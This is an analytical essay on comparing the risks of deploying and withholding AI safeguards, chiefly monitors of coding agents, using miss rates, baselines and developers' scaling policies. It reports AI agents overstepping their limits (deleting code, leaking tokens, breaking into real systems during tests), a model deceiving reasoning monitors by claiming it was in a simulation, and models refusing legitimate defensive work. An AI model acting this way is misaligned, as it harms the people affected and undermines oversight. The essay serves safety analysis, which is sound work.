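# Comparing the Risks of Deploying and Withholding an AI Safeguard That Could Fail

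## What is being decided and what can go wrong

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to prevent or catch harm, either by keeping an AI system in check or by using one in place of a riskier process. Examples include filters that block dangerous requests, monitors that watch AI programs at work, and driverless cars that replace human drivers. Safeguards sometimes fail. The protections, people and habits already in place also fail, although usually nobody has measured how often. A developer or regulator deciding whether to introduce a safeguard therefore has to compare two imperfect options, often with good figures for only one.

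Suppose a company runs AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by editing files, running commands and using websites with little supervision. The agents take a million actions a month. Staff spot-check some of these actions afterwards and otherwise rely on the agents not to cause harm. The company is considering an automatic monitor, a second AI model that would examine each action before it runs and block any that look harmful.

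The harm in question is mostly undramatic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering report from the AI developer Anthropic, lists incidents from the company's own use of agents. Agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* added cases on real websites. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

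### How the monitor can fail

The most obvious failure is a missed case, in which the monitor approves an action it should have blocked. Anthropic's engineers examined the cases missed by the monitor in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In most of them, the monitor had correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had authorized the action. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the monitor treated this as consent to overwrite the change's history, which the user had never mentioned.

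Agents can also mislead monitors, and a monitor that stops most harmful actions may still let through the worst. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It studied three in depth and checked which monitors would have caught them. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the one that worried Anthropic most, because the model had argued in that reasoning that it was in a simulation. In that incident, the model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

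A false alarm is the opposite error, in which the monitor treats a harmless action as harmful. Vaughan (2026) reports on a personal blog that after a July update, the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, flagged routine uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old version four days later. The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, the blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way after a single retry.

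Some blocks cause lasting damage that would not have happened without the monitor. If the company's monitor stops an agent halfway through moving customer records, the records may end up in neither place. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) describes a real case in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's top models for help with the defence, but the models refused. Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one", and used a Chinese company's model instead.

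The monitor can also weaken other protections. Staff who know that it examines every action may read fewer actions themselves, and managers may give the agents access they would have refused before. Testing the monitor alone does not reveal either change.

### Failures that nobody counts

The spot checks fail too, and in similar ways. A reviewer may never open the harmful action, may skim it, or may read it a week after the damage. The monitor records a verdict on every action, so someone can later show that a verdict was wrong, but an action that nobody read has no verdict to check. A month without reported incidents may mean either that the agents behaved well or that nobody looked.

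Anthropic's security tests show how long such failures can last. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. A test environment that should have had no internet access had an open connection, and Claude models used it to break into real systems. Anthropic searched for such incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one of its own. It first identified three affected organisations, two of which had not noticed the intrusion, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch that was found in August to contain a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The invented company has no proper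 count of its own, so it does not know whether the result would be reassuring or alarming.

An existing protection can be off when it should be on, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. People can also overrule a correct warning. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some flagged training environments as false positives, so flawed ones stayed in use longer than they should have.

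According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI ran a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months and compared the results with employees' reports. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported through internal channels, and it found additional incidents. The comparison would not reveal harmful actions that both the monitor and the employees missed.

### Rates and baselines

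Suppose that ten out of 10,000 of the company's actions are harmful. The base rate, the share of all events that are harmful, is then one in 1,000. If the monitor blocks eight of the ten, its detection rate is 80%, and the other two are missed cases. If it also blocks 100 of the 9,990 harmless actions, its false alarm rate is about 1%.

Only eight of the 108 blocked actions, or about 7%, are harmful. Harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that a 1% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real catches. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the same monitor would produce 80 true alarms and 99 false ones. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) measured a detector of information leaks by AI agents and reports that 24% of the actions it flagged were real leaks. The share flagged also depends on whether actions or whole task runs are counted.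 At a nominal rate of one flag per 20 actions, 59% of the agents' task runs had at least one flag.

Harmful actions may be much rarer than one in 1,000. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's internal monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of agent sessions, and that many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing it.

A monitor's operator can usually trade missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that scores a model's output for safety as it appears and raises an alarm when the score drops below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold means fewer missed cases and more false alarms. Claude Code's two-stage monitor has the same trade-off. On its own, the quick first filter wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. When a slower second check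 reviewed the actions the filter had stopped, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 real harmful actions to test on, so 17% is about nine misses.

A detection rate also depends on the test used to measure it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 90.3% for OpenAI's Codex reviewer on synthetic cases of agents overstepping their instructions. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found far worse results when they gave three coding agents routine maintenance jobs such as clearing out old files. The monitors approved 54% (Claude Code), 80% (Qwen Code) and 93% (Codex) of the actions that went beyond the user's permission, and blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorised ones. For 132 of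 the 143 unauthorised actions, the monitors had no rule to apply, because the limit that the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

Figures from ordinary use cannot replace such tests. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, 720 crossed a security boundary and went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 the reviewer should have refused.

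These rates all describe the monitor, but to judge it, the company also needs a baseline, the situation it compares the monitor's risk with. Anthropic's engineers wrote of their own monitor, "Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what you're comparing against." They thought it was a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for users who carefully approved every action by hand.

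### Why the failure rate does not settle the matter

If the company's staff read one action in 100, they would on average find only one in 100 harmful actions, even if they never made a mistake, and they would find it too late to stop it. A monitor that misses two in ten harmful actions fails often, but it still catches 80 times as many as the staff would.

People who do look at an action often approve it even when it is dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent that asked for permission as it went. Anthropic replaced one of the requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the monitor blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells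 the product, the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and results for blatant commands are a poor guide to subtle ones. Even so, the gap is large enough that the monitor would still be ahead after substantial correction. Trębacz and colleagues add that users who tire of approving actions manually switch the checks off or write rules that let almost anything through.

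On the other hand, a monitor that is nearly always right can do more harm than good. Suppose that only one of the 10,000 actions is harmful and would cost the company $5,000. The monitor catches it but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, at a cost of $100 in lost work each time. It is right about 99% of the actions, but its 100 false alarms cost $10,000, twice what it saved. The company will need better estimates than these round numbers, and it will have to resist omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from not acting to equal or smaller harm from acting.

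Yang and colleagues found an extreme version of this when they put a stronger model into Claude Code's monitor. Misses fell from ten out of 24 to one, but the stronger model had refused all 197 requests for a careful second look, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134, a problem that anyone judging the monitor only by its excellent detection rate would have missed.

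### The options

The company has more choices than yes and no.

| Option | What the company does | What protects it meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Lets the monitor block actions by all agents | The monitor, and whatever spot checks continue |
| Deploy to some users | Switches on blocking for certain teams or tasks | The monitor for those teams, spot checks for the rest |
| Run in shadow | Lets the monitor judge real actions and records its verdicts without acting on them | Spot checks |
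| Study first | Tests the monitor on staged or recorded actions, or measures how often the spot checks fail | Spot checks |
| Improve the current arrangement | Reads more actions, narrows the agents' access or states their limits more clearly | Better checks and tighter limits |
| Withhold | Does without the monitor | Spot checks |

Shadow running, further study and withholding leave the company with the same protection for now. They differ in what the company learns, and a study that nobody finishes has the same effect as withholding.

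Developers often combine the options. Before OpenAI used its Codex reviewer internally, Trębacz and colleagues compared its verdicts with approvals that users had already given in recorded sessions, which is close to shadow running. Anthropic introduced its Claude Code monitor in March 2026 as a preview for one class of subscriber and opened it to all users in July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August Anthropic made it the default on several plans, though large business customers still had to turn it on themselves. During the rollout, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the monitor with synthetic cases for two weeks, and Anthropic used the results to cut the monitor's miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%.

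Improving the current arrangement is easy to overlook because it involves no new product, but it produced the largest gains in the tests by Yang and colleagues. They added a statement to each request specifying whose files and which parts of the system the agent could touch. For the same recorded actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms also fell. When the agents repeated the jobs with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers took the statements from the benchmark's answer key, so a company that does not know its limits in advance should expect smaller gains. A company can also temporarily scale back the risky activity. After its break-ins, Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models while it built a monitor that could block escape attempts as they happened.

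### Who decides

Developers make most of these decisions, under safety policies they write themselves. They hear about false alarms quickly from annoyed customers but may never hear about a missed case that hurt someone else. They also earn more when agents work without interruption. Anthropic reports that business users of its monitor complete about 25% more code changes than others, which gives the company a commercial reason to deploy the monitor.

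Governments can overrule AI developers. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend public release of its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, Michigan Public reported. Alex Stamos, chief product officer of the software security company Corridor, argued that White House restrictions had made American models harder to use for defence. Officials can expect much more blame for an attack carried out with a model they allowed than for an attack that a model they held back might have stopped.

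Courts get involved only after someone has suffered harm, traced its source and sued. A judge could see from the monitor's log exactly which harmful action the monitor had approved. Spot checks leave no such evidence about actions nobody read, so a company that fears lawsuits can have a reason not to review them.

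## Choosing what the safeguard is compared with

The company with the AI agents could compare its monitor with at least six baselines, which lead to different conclusions about the monitor. If, as before, one in 1,000 of the company's million monthly actions is harmful and the monitor blocks 80% of those, about 200 harmful actions a month still take effect. The table compares that result with six baselines, using illustrative figures.

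| Baseline | Harmful actions a month under the baseline | With the monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current arrangement as it performs | 1,000 | 200 | Deploy |
| The world in two years without the monitor | 400 | 80 | Deploy if false alarms are cheap |
| No AI at all | 50 | 200 | Stop using the agents |
| A rival's agents | 600 | 200 | Deploy, and perhaps relax the monitor |
| Best feasible alternative | 100 | 200 | Narrow the agents' access first |
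| Flawless performance | 0 | 200 | Reject the monitor |

The natural first comparison is with the company's current arrangement, provided the company describes how it performs in practice. Its staff find about ten of the 1,000 harmful actions, too late to stop them. The baseline should reflect how many sensitive actions the reviewer actually opens, even if the company's handbook says that someone reviews all of them.

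The current arrangement will also change while the monitor is in use. Within two years the agents might take four million actions a month, while a better underlying model cuts the harmful share to one in 10,000. The monitor would then stop 320 harmful actions a month and produce about 40,000 false alarms, compared with 800 and about 10,000 today. False alarms per catch would rise from about 12 to 125, so a monitor worth having now could become a nuisance. If the agents did not improve, the case for the monitor would be much stronger, because there would be 4,000 harmful actions a month and staff reading the same number of actions as now would see only one in 400.

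Comparing the monitored agents with no AI at all can help the company decide whether to use agents, but not whether to monitor the agents it uses. If staff doing the work by hand would make 50 harmful mistakes a month, the monitored agents do four times as much damage as the staff. Agents without the monitor do 20 times as much, so rejecting the monitor would increase the damage if the company kept using agents. The no-AI baseline fits better when the AI system itself replaces a riskier process, as a driverless car replaces a human driver.

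A mediocre safeguard can look good when compared with a rival's agents. If 600 harmful actions per million get through at the rival, a monitor that caught only half of harmful actions would still pass the comparison. The company might even conclude that its monitor is stricter than necessary.

The best feasible alternative is usually the most demanding realistic baseline. Yang and colleagues found that stating an agent's limits in each request reduced errors sharply, so suppose that narrower access and clearer limits would bring harmful actions down to 100 a month. The monitor alone would leave more than that, but the company could use both. If the monitor still caught 80% of the remaining harmful actions, it would stop 80 a month instead of 800, and the benefit of stopping those 80 would have to outweigh its drawbacks. It might well catch fewer, since the harmful actions that remain under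 tighter limits are probably harder to recognise.

Every safeguard falls short of flawless performance, so that baseline cannot separate good safeguards from bad ones. Critics rarely name it, but they use it whenever they cite a safeguard's failures without giving a figure for any alternative.

### The US government's definition

US federal agencies have long faced this choice because they must estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out the method in Circular A-4. The 2003 version defines the baseline as "the best assessment of the way the world would look absent the proposed action". The Biden administration issued a revised circular in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text.

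The definition requires a projection, so OMB tells agencies to consider how markets will evolve, which other rules will be introduced and how far people will comply with existing rules. Considering compliance helps agencies avoid assuming that a rule works just because it exists. Agencies may assume that the future will resemble the present if that is reasonable. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice between them would significantly change the result, OMB advises agencies to consider using more than one.

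The circular does not bind AI companies, which choose their own baselines.

### Absolute and marginal risk

AI developers usually discuss baselines in terms of absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk with a system and its protections in place. Marginal risk is how much the system adds to the risk that would exist without it, so a marginal figure means little unless its author names the baseline. The monitored agents have an absolute risk of 200 harmful actions a month. Their marginal risk is 150 a month if the alternative is staff working by hand, and minus 800 if the alternative is the same agents without a monitor.

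The idea became prominent in AI through a dispute about open models, which anyone can download and run. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, for example, is little evidence of marginal risk by itself. Researchers also have to establish what a criminal could already do with a search engine or other existing tools, and how well existing defences would cope. They concluded that the research then available was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. They compared open models mainly with existing technology.

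Some developers have since added their competitors to the list of baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the London non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), identifies at least six companies whose safety policies explicitly or implicitly refer to such comparisons. Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, and easier to estimate than the absolute risk of rare catastrophes. But they consider the competitor baseline unusual, and doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

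### What developers allow themselves

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". This is a standard of absolute risk that, on its face, applies whatever other companies do.

However, according to Williams and colleagues, the first version of the policy, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, another developer only had to pass, or be about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, and would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

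In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The plans, which it would carry out regardless of its competitors, include keeping its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. The recommendations describe what all leading developers would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and Anthropic does not commit to following them alone. Anthropic said it made the change because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that people could easily have taken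 it for a binding promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Anthropic uses the term marginal risk analysis for an argument that its systems add less risk than they seem to, once one allows for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Whether those risks are unavoidable depends on who is acting. One company may be unable to change what its rivals do, but a government could, and so could the companies acting together.

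Anthropic has to disclose more when it finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead. It must then publish:

- what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and protections;
- how the comparison affected its risk assessment;
- any benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the technology;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

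If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission, must explicitly approve the risk report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic must always acknowledge when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if the model adds little to the existing danger. These are useful checks on a convenient argument, but most of them apply only if Anthropic first judges that the risk is high.

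So far Anthropic's judgements have been lower. Two of the four ratings in its August 2026 risk report rose, but neither went above "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic may need the marginal argument more in future. On 10 November it told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based that judgement on the models it expects to build, and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold.

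OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk had changed, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to find that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a revision was under way, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, shows the company still applying the framework to its newest model.

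Google DeepMind has made its commitments somewhat less dependent on what other developers do. In February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Williams and colleagues found that this line had been removed by version 3.0, in September 2025. That version still allows Google DeepMind to adjust security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. The company also argues that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The passages that Williams and colleagues quote contain no conditions as specific as OpenAI's.

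Meta's February 2025 framework builds the comparison into its critical threshold, which a model reaches only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies release models that could each enable the same attack, neither model reaches the threshold, because the attack could still happen with the other model. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

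### How small steps add up

The main objection to the competitor baseline is that every developer can cite the others, so total risk rises through steps that each look minor. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic.

Suppose five developers each run a system that causes ten serious incidents a year, for a total of 50. Each considers it acceptable to weaken its safeguards if this adds no more than 10% to the current industry total. The first developer saves money on monitoring and adds five incidents, which brings the total to 55. The second may now add 5.5, because the baseline has risen. After each developer has added the full 10% once, the total is about 81 incidents a year. After a second round it is about 130, or 2.6 times the original figure, and nobody has broken the rule. If the developers had agreed to keep the total within 10% of the original 50, the first developer's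 five extra incidents would have used up the whole allowance.

Standards can also fall in one jump. Suppose four developers cause ten incidents a year each and a careless fifth causes 30, for a total of 70. If the four relax their standards until they cause 29 each, the total rises to 146. All four could still truthfully say they were more protective than the fifth, so OpenAI's promise to remain more protective would not by itself prevent this outcome. Whether its separate condition about overall risk would prevent it depends on what OpenAI counts as a meaningful increase.

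The objection is much stronger for some harms than for others. Each company's accidents largely add to the total harm. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the damage is no smaller because a rival's agent deletes someone else's. Williams and colleagues make the same point about harmful health advice, which reaches more people when more companies relax their safeguards. They also suggest that if one poorly controlled model had a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second could double the risk, even if the two didn't interact.

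Deliberate misuse is different, because an attacker can choose the least protected model. If a freely available model already gives a terrorist all the help that AI can provide, another company's strict filter may prevent very little. But relaxing the filter is harmless only if the terrorist knows about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since models with different strengths can be more useful together than apart.

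Even where the reasoning is sound, a company has trouble checking the facts. It has to judge a rival's capabilities from public statements and tests that may not be comparable, and developers struggle to judge even their own models. It also has to judge protections that the rival may keep secret, and it saves money if it concludes that they are weak. Williams and colleagues compare the resulting excuse to that of five asbestos mines that exposed the same worker, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could say that its own precautions would not have prevented the disease.

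Most of these considerations rule out the competitor as a baseline for the company with the monitor. The company's agents make accidental mistakes that harm its own customers, and the competitor's 600 harmful actions do not reduce those mistakes.

### The case against holding back alone

Anthropic argues that a careful developer can make the world less safe by stopping. If it pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

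The argument depends on what users and competitors would do. Suppose a careful developer has a million users and causes 10 incidents a year, while a careless rival causes 30 a year per million users. If the careful developer withdraws and all its users move to the rival, incidents rise from 10 to 30. If only a third move and the rest do without, the number stays at 10. If fewer move, withdrawing reduces harm. A developer that makes this argument should estimate how many users would switch and count the lost safety research separately, because that loss may matter more in the long run.

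The argument also supports staying in business more clearly than it supports weaker safeguards. If the careful developer stays but lets its incidents rise from ten to 29, it loses nearly all the benefit of staying. The exception is a safeguard so expensive that customers leave. This is a real possibility, since Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes part of the objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices more forcefully, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants the industry to slow down. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general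 release of new advanced models. OpenAI also favours slowing down through joint action by developers and governments (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). Both companies profit from staying in the race, which is a reason to check their claim that leaving it would be dangerous, though it does not make the claim false.

Anthropic's policy also commits it to higher standards in two situations that depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses its AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. Both commitments apply only when the evidence about competitors is strong, so Anthropic keeps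 its discretion when some rivals are close and their safety is unknown.

GovAI researchers Williams and Freund were ambivalent about the new policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they write that their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also point out that the old policy started from strong future protections, which Anthropic could lower if rivals did not keep up. The new policy starts from weaker protections, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

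They became more positive on closer reading. Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection, and they had already doubted that it would pause. If it had kept the old promise and then used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They preferred an open admission, with regular risk reports, to a promise that the company would not keep. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that Anthropic would largely be assessing its own work. Their judgement seems fair, but it mainly concerns candour, which does not prevent a company from taking each small step.

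### Making an honest choice

A decision-maker should fix the baseline before seeing the results, because the choice of baseline can decide a close result. Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research, for example, requires, among other conditions, that progress run at double the rate the company would expect without much help from AI. In its July revision, the company clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The same pace could therefore count toward the threshold when compared with a world without AI, but not when compared with the recent past.

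The revision took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report, in which Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the revision, and it declared the threshold met four months later anyway. But because the result was so close to the threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the revision was a clarification or a convenient adjustment.

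Decision-makers should also report results against at least two baselines. The company with the monitor could compare it with the current arrangement, which would show that the monitor is a large improvement, and with the best feasible alternative, which would show that narrower access should come first. A developer that compares itself with rivals should publish its absolute risk beside the comparison. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report covered both. Nobody needs to argue about which of two reasonable baselines is right if both lead to the same conclusion. Otherwise, the people who must approve the decision can see that it depends on the choice of baseline.

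Finally, the company should project how the current arrangement will change over the period in which the safeguard will be in use. It should write down how much it expects agent use to grow, how much better it expects the agents to become and whether it expects its staff to keep up with the checks, ideally with a high and a low estimate for each. It can replace these estimates with real figures as they arrive.

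A developer that expects its rivals to become more careless can use that forecast to excuse almost anything, so it should also report how the risk has changed since a fixed date. Each of the five developers in the example could have shown that its latest step added only 10% to the risk that would exist without it, but a comparison with the first year would have shown that incidents had risen from 50 to 130.

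## Estimating the risk of the current arrangement

Comparing the safeguard with the current arrangement requires an estimate of how often that arrangement fails. So far the company with the AI agents has only assumed a figure of 1,000 harmful actions a month. It now wants to measure the rate, counting only serious incidents, such as deleted customer records or a leaked login token. Nearly all of these occur on a few sensitive systems, so the company moves its reviewers from random spot checks to reading actions on those systems. In the first month they find 30 serious incidents. The true total is almost certainly higher, but the company can't tell from the count alone how much higher.

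### Why missing data looks like low risk

The monitor has a measured miss rate and false alarm rate, neither of them good, while the only figure for the reviewers is the 30 incidents they found. It is easy to assume that those were all the incidents and to treat the reviewers' unmeasured error rates as zero.

A month without reported incidents is evidence of safety only to the extent that reviewers would have found any incidents that occurred. Suppose a manager thinks the agents were equally likely to have caused no incidents or ten last month, and the reviewers found none. If the reviewers have a 30% chance of finding each incident, they would miss all ten about 3% of the time, so ten incidents are very unlikely. If they have a 1% chance of finding each one, they would miss all ten about 90% of the time, and the manager should still put the chance of ten incidents at about 47%, down from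 50%.

The managers who could commission an audit of the reviewers have little reason to do so. An audit will probably raise the number of known incidents, and they will have to explain the increase.

### Incident records

Most estimates begin with incident records, which omit minor harm more often than serious harm. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, cites estimates by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that 32% of injury crashes and at least 60% of crashes that only damage property are not reported to the police. Such records therefore understate the number of incidents and overstate their average severity.

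The estimate for injury crashes draws on police reports, insurance data and a national phone survey. The company can similarly survey staff anonymously about how many of the agents' mistakes they fixed without reporting them. It can also check how often someone restored a file from backup, since restores leave a record even when nobody reports the mistake.

Two independent searches of the same month can also be used to estimate the total number of incidents. Suppose an engineer searches the system logs for signs of damage and finds 40 serious incidents, 12 of which the reviewers also found. The reviewers therefore caught 30% of the incidents that the engineer found independently. If they caught the same share of all incidents, the 30 they found imply a total of 100. Ecologists estimate wild animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low when both searches tend to find the same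 incidents. This often happens because an incident such as a mass deletion is easy both to spot in a log and for a reviewer to recognise.

### Sampled audits and clean records

The company could instead draw actions at random and have an expert examine each one thoroughly. This avoids the main flaw of incident records, which is that they include only incidents that someone noticed. But serious incidents are rare. If 100 in a million actions cause a serious incident, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none of them about 90% of the time.

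Auditors can learn more from the same number of audited actions by sampling heavily where they expect harm. Suppose the sensitive systems account for 20,000 of the million actions. If an audit of 2,000 of those actions finds nine incidents, the sensitive systems probably had about 90. An audit of 2,000 of the other 980,000 actions may well find none.

A sample with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 2,000 clean actions the bound is 0.15%, so the sample is consistent with up to about 1,470 incidents among the 980,000 actions outside the sensitive systems, far more than the audit found inside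 them.

By the same rule, a month without incidents is consistent with an average of up to three incidents a month, however many actions the agents took.

The rule also requires independent trials under the same conditions, but real failures often share a cause. For example, one outside partner had built all the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. A hundred thousand clean runs in sealed environments would have given no information about the unsealed ones.

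### Planted cases

The most direct way to test the reviewers is to plant cases for them to find. The company's security team stages 50 harmless imitations of serious incidents and mixes them in with the real actions. The reviewers find 15, a detection rate of 30%. With only 50 cases, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 44%.

If the reviewers catch real incidents at the same rate, the 30 they found are 30% of the total, so the total is about 100. Dividing 30 by the two ends of the interval gives a range of roughly 70 to 160. The number of real incidents the reviewers find in a month also varies by chance. Allowing for that widens the range to about 60 to 170, and even the low end is twice the recorded count.

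Above all, the calculation assumes that planted cases resemble real ones. Suppose the reviewers found 12 of 20 planted mass deletions and three of 30 planted cases of quiet data copying, for detection rates of 60% and 10%. If their 30 real finds consist of 18 deletions and 12 cases of copying, the totals are about 30 deletions and 120 cases of copying, or 150 incidents instead of the 100 given by the simple calculation. The simple estimate is too low because deletions, which are easier to detect, made up 40% of the planted cases but only 20% of the real ones.

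Other errors can push the estimate either way. Security staff may invent cases that are easy to recognise, and reviewers who suspect a test read more carefully. Both make the reviewers' catch rate look higher than it is. If they catch only 15% of real incidents, the total is 200. On the other hand, a real incident may lead to an angry customer call that alerts the reviewers, which a staged one won't. The reviewers may also have been wrong about some of their 30 finds. If five were harmless, the estimate falls to about 83.

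The company can reduce these errors by basing planted cases on real incidents and planting a few every week instead of all at once. Timing matters because attention fades. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

Regularly planting test requests also reveals when a protection is switched off. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's bioweapon filters failed to run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A harmless test request each week would probably have exposed the gap much sooner.

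The detection rate also affects what a clean record implies. If reviewers find only 30% of incidents, a month in which they find none is consistent with an average of up to ten a month, compared with up to three if they found every incident.

### Replaying past cases

A company can also check what its protections would have done in past cases. When Anthropic did this with three of its break-ins, it found that the filters in its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three and that the Claude Code monitor would have blocked two. But a company can only test cases that somebody has already found, and those are probably easier to detect than the rest.

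Replaying an incident can also show how much a good outcome owed to luck. In one of the break-ins, an unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realised that the systems were real. Anthropic restarted the model from points partway through the incident, and in most of these reruns it carried on attacking. The original incident alone would have made the model seem more restrained than it was.

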